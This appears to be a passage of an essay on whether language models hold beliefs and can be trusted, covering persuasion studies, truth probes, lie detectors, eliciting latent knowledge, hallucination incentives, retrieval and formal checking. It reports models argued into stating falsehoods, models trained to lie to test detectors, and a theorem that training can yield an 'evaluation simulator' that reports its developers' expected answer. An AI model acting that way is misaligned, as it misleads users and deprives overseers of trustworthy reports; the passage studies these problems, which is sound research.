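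A conversation can change what a model says much more than that. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five facts that people rarely give up, including that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tried to argue eight models available in October 2025 out of each fact, then did the same with eight successors in February 2026. Each dialogue lasted 20 turns, with a new tactic at every turn and no evidence about the fact itself. For example, they appealed to friendship, or got the model to concede that its convictions were only statistical products of its training and then asked how it could be sure of anything.

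Every model gave in at some point. Some of the older ones denied evolution after agreeing that partners need shared beliefs, and DeepSeek Reasoner stated that the Earth is flat when the user asked it to be vulnerable. The newer models held out longer and mostly resisted appeals to friendship, but they still gave in to the philosophical arguments. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these facts as core beliefs, since a person who cannot answer a clever argument that the Earth is not round usually still believes that it is.

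The scoring made failure easy to find. The researchers ran each dialogue five times and counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in even one run. People sometimes go along with an insistent stranger too, but the researchers didn't put them through the same 20 turns, so the comparison with humans rests on other psychological research.

These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. One study asked plain questions in separate prompts and found consistent answers, while the other found that arguing with the model at length could change its answers. A conversation does not change the weights, so a model that has just called the Earth flat will call it round again in a new conversation. While it calls the Earth flat, it may have stopped treating "the Earth is round" as true, or it may only be going along with the user. Its answers look the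 same either way, and Sokol and colleagues suggest examining its activations at that moment.

### Probes for truth

A probe that could detect whether a model holds a sentence true would settle such cases. In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried to build one by training it on sentences labelled true or false, and it was impressively accurate. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not". Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of such probes on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences. The probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences, which shows that they had learned to detect something other than truth.

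Researchers can easily add negations to a set of sentences, but they have more trouble separating truth from the other properties that go along with it. They can label only sentences whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all the true ones are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. A probe trained on those labels could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

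*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to do without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It then looks for a direction in the activations that assigns probabilities p₊ and p₋ to the two versions so as to minimise

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises uncertainty. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 when both are 0.5. The hope was that few things in a network besides its knowledge would keep both terms low.

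Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p₊ to 1 and p₋ to 0 for questions containing the letter z, and do the reverse for all others. The probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the total loss would be zero. The proof leaves open whether training would ever find such a useless probe.

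Farquhar and colleagues showed that label-free probes can detect a prominent feature of the prompt instead of what the model knows. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes had classified the reviews well without the added words, but now their accuracy fell to chance, and many separated Banana from Shed perfectly instead. In another version, the prompt gave the opinion of someone called Alice, introduced as an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the prompt had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was as clear. Farquhar and colleagues predicted that later methods would also struggle to separate what a model knows from what a character in the text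 believes.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and checked 8,916 of the models' answers by hand. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to pick out the false answers, especially when the same character gave both the right and wrong answers.

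*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on models whose beliefs were known. Cooney trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed and verified the hidden belief in their written reasoning. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the trained models, the three that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, which read the written reasoning, still did well, with an accuracy of 82 per cent averaged over lies and honest answers, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney had chosen models whose beliefs appeared in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

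### Facts a model ranks first and never states

A model can also store more than its answers show, without any pretence. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Inside-Out* by comparing ways of scoring possible answers to a question. They paired every correct answer with every wrong one and defined the model's knowledge under each scoring method as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

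One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion weights:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
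| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Using the model's probability of writing each answer as the score ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, and using the model's own check does so in five. The probe, which reads the activations for the question and answer together, ranks the correct answer higher in all eight. Yet in 1,000 attempts the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", a correct answer.

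Across about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion weights, the probe found on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 answers raised the share of questions answered correctly from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing, the share rose to 32 per cent.

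All this depends on the probe tracking correctness, which other truth probes have failed to do. Comparing answers to the same question rules out some other explanations, such as the probe detecting only which questions are easy, but not all of them. In the Volvo example, a probe that scored answers higher for repeating a word from the question would also have got all eight pairs right, though this would seldom work for questions about who wrote a book. If the gap is real, it looks more like having a word on the tip of one's tongue than like lying, since the models often did better when asked to check an answer than when asked to produce one.

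A model might also be unable to tell how much it has stored. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on invented diaries. Each diarist had written one to eight entries, each a separate document in the training text. The models also saw examples of the task of recalling all of one diarist's entries in order. For diarists not in those examples, small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. Larger models stopped at the right number more often. The size at which this ability appeared depended on the model's design. A 125-million-weight model from the OPT family did well when trained on enough diaries, while Flan-T5 models needed about six times as many weights to improve at all.

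The task was much easier when all of a person's entries were in a single document, so the hard part was collecting facts that the model had learned separately. Knowing when to stop reciting is a narrow skill, and the models had thousands of examples to learn it from. This skill also differs from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right.

### The weather reporter

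Developers could try to train a model to be honest rather than detect dishonest answers afterwards. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the difficulty of doing this and called the problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers see the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can reward it for correct answers about those three things. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't mention. Sunshine affects the measurements, so a capable AI may be able to work this out, perhaps better than the developers can. But because the developers don't know the correct answer, they can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

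Suppose an AI's developers assume that warm, dry days are sunny, and this is true of every day they use for training. Suppose the AI has also learned that a certain wind pattern means haze, which the developers don't know. Such an AI might report its own best guess about whether it is sunny, or it might work out what the developers would conclude and report that instead. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of AI an evaluation simulator.

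| | Sun shining | Developers' guess | Honest AI | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training day, warm and dry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training day, cold and wet | no | no | no | no |
| Later day, warm, dry and hazy | no | yes | no | yes |

Both get full marks throughout training. They differ only on the hazy day, when the developers most need an honest answer.

### The theorem and its assumptions

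The theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 generalises this example. It covers training that rewards an AI for matching the best guess of an evaluator that makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under others. According to the theorem, if the training method does not favour any of the AIs that perform perfectly in training over the rest, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

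The proof compares two goals: giving the most probable answer and giving the answer the evaluator would give. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals. An AI that always aims to give the evaluator's answer then performs perfectly in training, and an indifferent method gives no basis for rejecting it. When the evaluator is wrong, this AI gives the same wrong answer.

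The problem is worse if the evaluator already makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, because repeating them then gets more reward than answering honestly. Under some further technical conditions, every AI that performs perfectly is then a simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the AI can't learn to reproduce them.

Several assumptions make the problem easier than in practice. The AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so "sunshine" means the same to both. The AI is never wrong about what it observes, and every question asks for the value of one variable. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a capable enough AI with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. Rewarding true answers there also rewards honesty, but training can still produce an AI that behaves differently later.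 An AI with concepts that people lack would add another difficulty, since it's unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that doesn't exist in its picture of the world.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference. If nothing in training favours the honest AI over the simulator, it follows almost at once that we may get the simulator. Real training does favour some solutions, because some are easier for a network to learn. Predicting what a particular group of developers would say might take more machinery than reporting an estimate the AI has already made, or it might take less, since a model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting what people say. The theorem doesn't establish which takes more machinery or how often training would produce a simulator. A method that produced an honest AI 99 times out of 100 would be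 consistent with it.

Developers can also improve the evaluator. Astronomers could only infer Neptune's position until Johann Galle pointed a good telescope at it in 1846, and better instruments could likewise let developers check for sunshine. The theorem applies only as long as the evaluator still goes wrong under some conditions. Friedl and colleagues expect there will always be facts of interest that nobody can observe directly.

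Their result covers training that depends only on the AI's behaviour, and they leave feedback from its internal states to future work. A truth probe could supply such feedback. But on the sentences people can label, "true" and "what people would judge true" coincide, so the probe could learn to detect either, just as the weather reporter could learn to report either. Intervening on the network might distinguish the two. If researchers could find the AI's estimate of the sunshine and its estimate of the developers' verdict, they could change one at a time and see which one changes the answer.

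## Reasons to trust an answer that cannot be inspected

Someone who asks a language model which city the Eiffel Tower is in mainly wants the right answer, and cares less about whether the model believes it. But critics argue that she should not trust a source unless someone can inspect or check its grounds. Philosophers were disputing a similar demand made of people long before anyone applied it to language models.

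### A dependable process

In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, so a woman with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming when she sees one coming, even if she knows nothing about the retina. Goldman's opponents, the internalists, hold that she also needs reasons that she could find by thinking. Lenat and Marcus set a stricter standard for trustworthy AI, which must give reasons for its reasons until it reaches a known source.

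People trust experts whose reasoning they cannot assess, which is a problem for the view that trust requires inspection. A patient could ask for the studies behind a prescription but could seldom judge them. Experts rely on one another in the same way. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at some of its numbers. A critic of language models can reply that somebody could explain each number in that paper, whereas nobody could explain how GPT-3 arrived at an answer.

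Human memory is harder to dismiss, because often nobody can supply the grounds for what a person remembers. Goldman later described a woman called Sally who read in the science pages of the New York Times that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Most people would say that she is justified, and even that she knows it. Yet Sally has lost the same connection between a statement and its source that Metzler and colleagues complained a language model loses.

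Goldman changed the story so that Sally had read about broccoli in a tabloid. Her state of mind today would be the same, but he thought her belief would be unjustified because she got it in an unreliable way. So a forgotten source can still count for or against a belief. This only partly supports trusting language models, because their pretraining text includes both newspapers and tabloids.

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists. Norman's clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York, but BonJour thought it would be irrational for him to accept it. A person who relied on a language model without any idea how often it was right would be in much the same position, however good the model was. But Norman could get evidence of his reliability without anyone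 looking inside his head, by writing down his next fifty visions and checking them against the newspapers.

A model's good record can give even someone who insists on reasons a reason to trust its answer, provided that the record covers the right kind of question. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of capital cities right and 20 per cent of little-known people's birthdays. On a test of "factual questions" that mixed the two, it could get almost any score between those figures, depending on the proportions. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any single answer belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and it is unclear which rate to use. With people, we have a rough idea of which abilities go together. If a physician can explain what insulin does, for example, we can also rely on them not to recommend drinking acid.

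### Marcus's tests and Alexander's replies

GPT-2's abilities were not linked in this way. In his essay for The Gradient, Marcus reported that GPT-2 got about 20.6 per cent right on his pilot benchmark. The model had correctly matched Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai with their languages, so he tried five places that he expected to appear less often in its training text. It matched only Figueres, in Spain, correctly. Its answers included fluent Creole for someone who grew up in Mykonos and fluent English for someone who grew up in Hamburg.

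The model's answers also changed between attempts. Marcus gave it a passage saying that Delphi is in Greece and asked which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks. Its answers to the same prompt were Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". A user who saw only the first answer would have overestimated the model.

With GPT-3, the difficulty was more often the wording of the prompt. In Marcus and Davis's tests, it classified cranberry juice with a little grape juice as safe only when the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, then offered two options. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran a small number of tests for them. He compared the model to an improvising actor who never breaks character and makes up whatever he doesn't know.

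Scott Alexander then tried the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. The new model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples by hand. He blamed some of the remaining failures on the questions. For example, the model still continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but few Americans would mention being fluent in English. When he instead asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered English.

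Marcus looked for failures, and Alexander retested only prompts that had already failed, so neither was measuring reliability. GPT-2's answers varied so much that even an unchanged model would have got some of those prompts right on a second try, about two of the nine if it had a 20.6 per cent chance on each. Five to seven is clearly better, so the improvement was probably real, but fifteen prompts are too few to show how large it was.

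Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in his second reply on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed. He had also given Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. She got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3, and Alexander asked whether she also lacked a model of the world.

The bet would have settled little about trust, because two skilled people who try hundreds of prompts will find failures even in a system that is nearly always right. Marcus's diagnosis, that such systems lack a model of the world, is more relevant. A track record covers the kinds of question that people have already asked. If a model answers those correctly by a method that works only for familiar cases, as GPT-2 did with large cities, its accuracy will not extend to new ones. Looking inside the model could reveal this in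 advance. Inspection would then be useful evidence about reliability, though trust would not always require it.

### Confidence that matches the record

A model that gets 80 per cent of questions right is much more useful if the user can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. This depends partly on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which he gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability.

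Calibration is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One states a confidence of 80 per cent every time. The other states 95 per cent for 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 20 per cent for the remaining 20, of which 4 are right. Both are calibrated, but someone using the second model can ignore its doubtful answers and rely on the rest, which are right 95 per cent of the time. The first model gives its user no way to tell which answers are doubtful.

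Language models often come out of pretraining well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give to possible answers are close to how often those answers are correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Most users see only a sentence, which may sound equally sure whether the model gave the answer a probability of 95 per cent or 20 per cent.

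### Why a model makes up a birthday

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. The researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

During pretraining, a model can learn to spell new words from examples because spelling has patterns. But a person's name doesn't indicate his birthday. If the training text doesn't give the birthday, the model can learn only that a date belongs in the answer. Because it imitates its training text, it will tend to give a date anyway, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

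The paper estimates how often this will happen using an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that, of ten statements about birthdays, four are about Einstein's, three are about Marie Curie's, and the other three are each about a different obscure person's. Three of the ten concern someone who appears only once, so by Turing's estimate about 30 per cent of further statements from the same source will concern people who have not appeared at all. When many names appear only once, the sample must have missed many others.

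Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on errors. For facts without any pattern, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.
- m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, taking the question with the fewest.
- N is the number of training examples.
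- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's own statements and the share of training statements that the model rates above a certain probability.

If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, m is 364 and N is a billion, the second and third terms are each about 0.005, so a model with perfect calibration in this sense would get at least 19 per cent of such questions wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, which makes the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

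The limit assumes that every statement in the training text is true, so false statements may increase the errors. It applies to any system that learns the statistics of text from examples, however it stores facts and even if its workings are fully readable. A model's errors about birthdays therefore do not come from its opacity, although critics often made the two complaints together. An ordinary database built from the same text would lack the same birthdays, but it would leave those entries blank.

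A language model can also say that it doesn't know. Pretraining discourages this, because a model that always declined to answer would make no errors but would imitate its training text poorly. Later training can encourage it, and Kalai and colleagues' second step explains why developers have not encouraged it more.

### A guess is free

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and declining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess is worth

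0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8

and a model does better by declining. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. A developer who wants to be at the top of the rankings therefore has a reason to train a model to guess. The paper does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this pressure.

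"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. A model with confidence p expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, an answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as declining. The paper suggests adding this scoring to tests that developers already care about, including programming tests, because a separate test for hallucination is easy to ignore.

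### Scores in late 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that charges one point for an error. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, including one about the energy content of coke made from bituminous coal. Models have to answer from their weights, without searching, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than being wrong. The score is

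100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero in November 2025, so one that declined every question would have come fourth.

Artificial Analysis published the later results in *AA-Omniscience* for GPT-5.5, a subsequent update for Claude Fable 5.1, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for Claude Fable 5.2. The percentages of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point. The last column ignores partly right answers.

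| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Score | Chance that a definite answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 44 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | 74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, revised questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 87 |

The revised version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so if anything the last row understates the improvement. In about a year, the best models went from giving nearly as many wrong answers as right ones to giving more than six right answers for every wrong one. The questions are deliberately hard, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

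Most of this progress came from knowing more, not from declining more often. Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right, compared with just under half for Claude 4.1 Opus. Much lower rates are possible, and the lowest that Artificial Analysis reports on the revised questions is 4 per cent, for a version of Google's Gemini 4. But a model can get a low rate by hardly answering anything. On an earlier list, the lowest rate, 1 per cent, was for a model with only about a billion weights.

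Whether 87 per cent is good enough depends on how serious a mistake is. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, so even a well-calibrated model would give a fair number of wrong answers. If the penalty were 9 and Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same answers, its score would be 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. It might decline more often if the instructions mentioned the higher penalty, and checking whether it does would be a reasonable test of whether its confidence can guide a physician as well as a quiz player.

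### Writing the facts down

A high score will not satisfy a critic who wants to see where an answer came from. One remedy is to move the facts out of the weights and into a store that people can read.

The comparison between language models and databases of facts began with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". The paper counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap. On facts from Wikidata, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first 32.3 per cent of the time. A knowledge base that software had extracted from Wikipedia sentences stating those facts scored 33.8 per cent. BERT did best, at 74.5 per cent, where each subject has one answer and each answer one subject, as with capitals, but scored only 24.3 per cent where both can have several, as with countries that maintain diplomatic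 relations.

These scores could be too low, because a model may fail on one wording of a prompt and succeed on another. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) notes, for example, that "Obama is a ___ by profession" may work less well than "Obama worked as a ___". The scores could also be too high, because some answers are easy to guess. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) lists follow-up tests that removed the easy guesses or added negated sentences.

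If a model can fill one gap, someone can ask it thousands of questions and store the answers in a database. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) describes an entry in a competition to build a knowledge base this way. Anyone can read and correct the database, but correcting it does not change the model. The database records the model's answers, not the full contents of its weights. It contains only the relations somebody thought to ask about, and each entry is as doubtful as the answer it came from. It would also miss facts like the maker of the Volvo B58, which Gemma could recognise but never wrote.

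Verga and colleagues connected the two, so that changing the store could change the answers. Their system, Facts as Experts, has a memory of 1.54 million Wikidata triplets. Given "Charles Darwin was born in ___", the network computes a query, selects the key (Charles Darwin, born in) and retrieves "United Kingdom". It then combines this with what it would have predicted from its own weights:

q = λc + (1 − λ)f

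Here c comes from the network's own processing, f comes from the memory, and q determines the answer. The network sets λ to its estimate of the probability that the memory has no relevant fact.

On a set of quiz questions, the system got 63.3 per cent right, against 53.4 per cent for a similar model without the memory. In another test, the researchers removed the relevant facts from both the training text and the memory. Adding them to the memory afterwards, with no further training, raised the share of correct answers from 38.7 to 48.0 per cent. But when they replaced answers in the memory with plausible false ones that contradicted the pretraining text, the system gave the new answer to only 30 per cent of the questions. People could read and edit the memory, but they couldn't be sure that an edit would change the system's answers.

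Two other research teams published systems in 2020 that fetch passages of ordinary text instead of triplets. In this method, called retrieval, the program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question, and the network reads them before it answers. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that relevant passages had raised BERT's scores on the gap-filling test significantly. Retrieval has an advantage over a memory of triplets because nobody has to translate the documents into subjects and relations first, and each passage comes with an author and a date.

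### A memory of a million sentences

*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds a readable memory into the network. The memory has a million entries, each a sequence of up to 16 tokens that anyone can turn back into text, such as a statement of the Eiffel Tower's height. Every layer can look up entries. Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow, so each key combines two half-keys from separate lists of 1,000, and the network compares the query with those lists instead. This produces a short list of candidates, from which the network picks the closest match.

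By default, 20 per cent of the entries are facts that people chose and training can't change. Training fills the other 80 per cent with whatever helps the network predict text. Yu and colleagues intend these entries to hold what they call implicit knowledge, such as grammar and loose associations. These entries can also be decoded into words, but the method doesn't guarantee that the words describe what each entry contributes.

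After training on 100,000 examples, the model correctly filled in the missing item in a fact 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for an ordinary transformer. The comparison favours the model with the memory, because the test questions came from the memory's fixed entries and the researchers had kept those facts out of the training examples. The gain was less than one percentage point on judging whether a statement was true, where an ordinary model can rely more on general patterns.

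In a test of the relations between things, at least one layer of the network had retrieved a relevant entry from its memory for 71 per cent of the correct answers but only 23 per cent of the wrong ones, so retrieval evidently helped. For the other 29 per cent of correct answers, no layer had found a relevant entry, so the answers must have come from somewhere else in the network. Yu and colleagues also replaced the top candidate at two layers with the most relevant entry in the memory. The share of missing items that the model supplied correctly rose only from 79.1 to 81.0 per cent, which means it still got about a fifth of them wrong.

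An explicit store makes the facts readable, but the weights still determine what the question means, which entry is relevant, how far to rely on it and what follows from it. Cyc avoids this by using written rules for the reasoning as well, but people have to write them. ExplicitLM also needs people to choose its fixed facts by hand.

### When the source does not support the answer

A program that retrieves documents can cite a real, readable source that doesn't support its statement. In 2023 the computer scientists Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people compare the answers of four AI search engines with the pages they cited. The citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those products are now old, and current ones may do much better.

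Searching does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, a model still scores better under ordinary marking by making something up.

Still, a citation makes an error much easier to find. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented cases. They had believed the cases were real, but could have discovered the error quickly by looking them up in a law library, without access to the model's weights.

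### Checks that ignore the model

Some answers are even easier to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. The check works equally well whether the answer came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

Proof checkers extend this to much of mathematics. A person or machine writes a proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program such as Lean checks each step. The part of the program that must be correct for the results to be trusted is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, and it checks a proof from an unreadable network in the same way as any other. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. If a definition of "number" accidentally leaves out the odd ones, a valid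 proof about "all numbers" doesn't cover them.

Such checks also work for some historical questions. Suppose a historian has a coded dispatch from a seventeenth-century ambassador, in which each letter stands for another, and a language model proposes a key. The historian can apply the key to the whole dispatch and see whether readable French comes out.

If the key turns a full page of code into French, it is almost certainly right. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and hardly any would do this except the right one and a few very close to it. The historian doesn't need to know why the model tried that key.

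These cases show that the critics' premise about grounds is ambiguous. The grounds of a claim are the reasons for thinking it true, such as a proof or a key that produces readable text. The causes of an answer are the events in the network that produced it. Critics were right that nobody could determine the causes from the weights in 2020, but a model can still provide grounds that anyone can check. A proof would establish its conclusion even if it had no connection to how the network reached that conclusion.

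Many claims don't come with grounds of this kind. Nobody can check a claim about a private conversation that left no record, or check a forecast for 2035 before that year. Claims of completeness are a common problem in office work. A lawyer can look up each case in a model's summary, but she would have to redo the research to be sure that it omitted no important case. It is even harder to check whether a particular patient would do better with surgery, because he can't both have it and go without it, so the physician can only compare him with other patients. A model's statements about its own reasons are also hard to check, because they describe causes that nobody can read directly.

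People can judge such claims only by the model's record on similar questions that they could check. This raises the generality problem again, because the questions people can check may differ from the rest in ways that matter. The weather-reporting AI that gave its developers' best guess instead of its own was right about every day they could check. Checking more such days would not have exposed it, but evidence from inside the network might have.

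## What learning like a human could mean

Even a perfect record of correct answers would not meet the objection that language models do not learn as people do. Critics meant several things by it, though, and often moved from one to another without saying so. A machine could learn like a human in at least five senses:

- **Starting assumptions.** It begins with a person's inductive biases, so it favours the same generalisations over others that fit its data equally well.
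- **Data.** It needs about as much experience as a person does.
- **Stages.** It learns things in the same order, with the same mistakes along the way.
- **Generalisation.** It draws the same conclusions about new cases from the same examples.
- **Contact.** It learns by acting in the world and dealing with other people.

Marcus's essay for The Gradient conflated some of these. It treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's view that intelligence comes from experience, with hardly anything innate, and concluded that the view had so far failed even with a massive amount of data. But Locke meant the experience of someone who sees and handles things, and GPT-2 was trained only on web pages. Its failure could mean that it lacked the right starting assumptions or the right kind of experience.

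A system can learn like a human in one sense but not in another. The small network in Marcus's example of binary numbers had as much data as people get, the same four pairs, but it answered 1110 where people answer 1111. A robot that learned to cook by making ten million omelettes and getting feedback from its owner would have plenty of contact with the world, but it would need far more practice than a child. Children usually recite "one, two, three, four" before they can hand over exactly three blocks. An engineer could take a network through the same stages by training it on number words first and blocks later, but the matching order would not be evidence about the network's starting assumptions.

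### Behaving like people

A model could behave like a person without having learned like a human in any of the five senses of that phrase. Similarly, a forger can reproduce a signature without having learned to write as its owner did.

For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, people pressed E if a compound was an English word and R if it wasn't. One participant rejected "bunkpunk" but also "seaplane". The language model gets the instructions and the transcript so far, and gives a probability to each possible response. Its score is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the person's response. The score is 0.22 if p is 0.8 and 2.30 if p is 0.1, so a lower score means a closer match. A model that was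 certain of the correct answer would do very badly on "seaplane", because the participant got it wrong.

Binz and colleagues compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that had also gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. Post-training nearly always made the models less human-like. The average change, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images. These effects are very small, since psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. But the gap is growing. For instruction training, it rose from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models were becoming more human-like.

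After post-training, models' most probable answers matched people's choices less often. This would not have happened if the models had only become more predictable than people. The gap between base and post-trained models was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from their writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites those shortcuts.

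None of this measures learning. Centaur, the model that improved most, improved through fine-tuning on records of earlier psychology experiments. It then predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on new tasks (d = 0.28), but people don't acquire their habits by reading such records. Training on images gives models a little of the contact with the world that critics found missing, but it made them behave slightly less like people.

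### Prediction and interpretation

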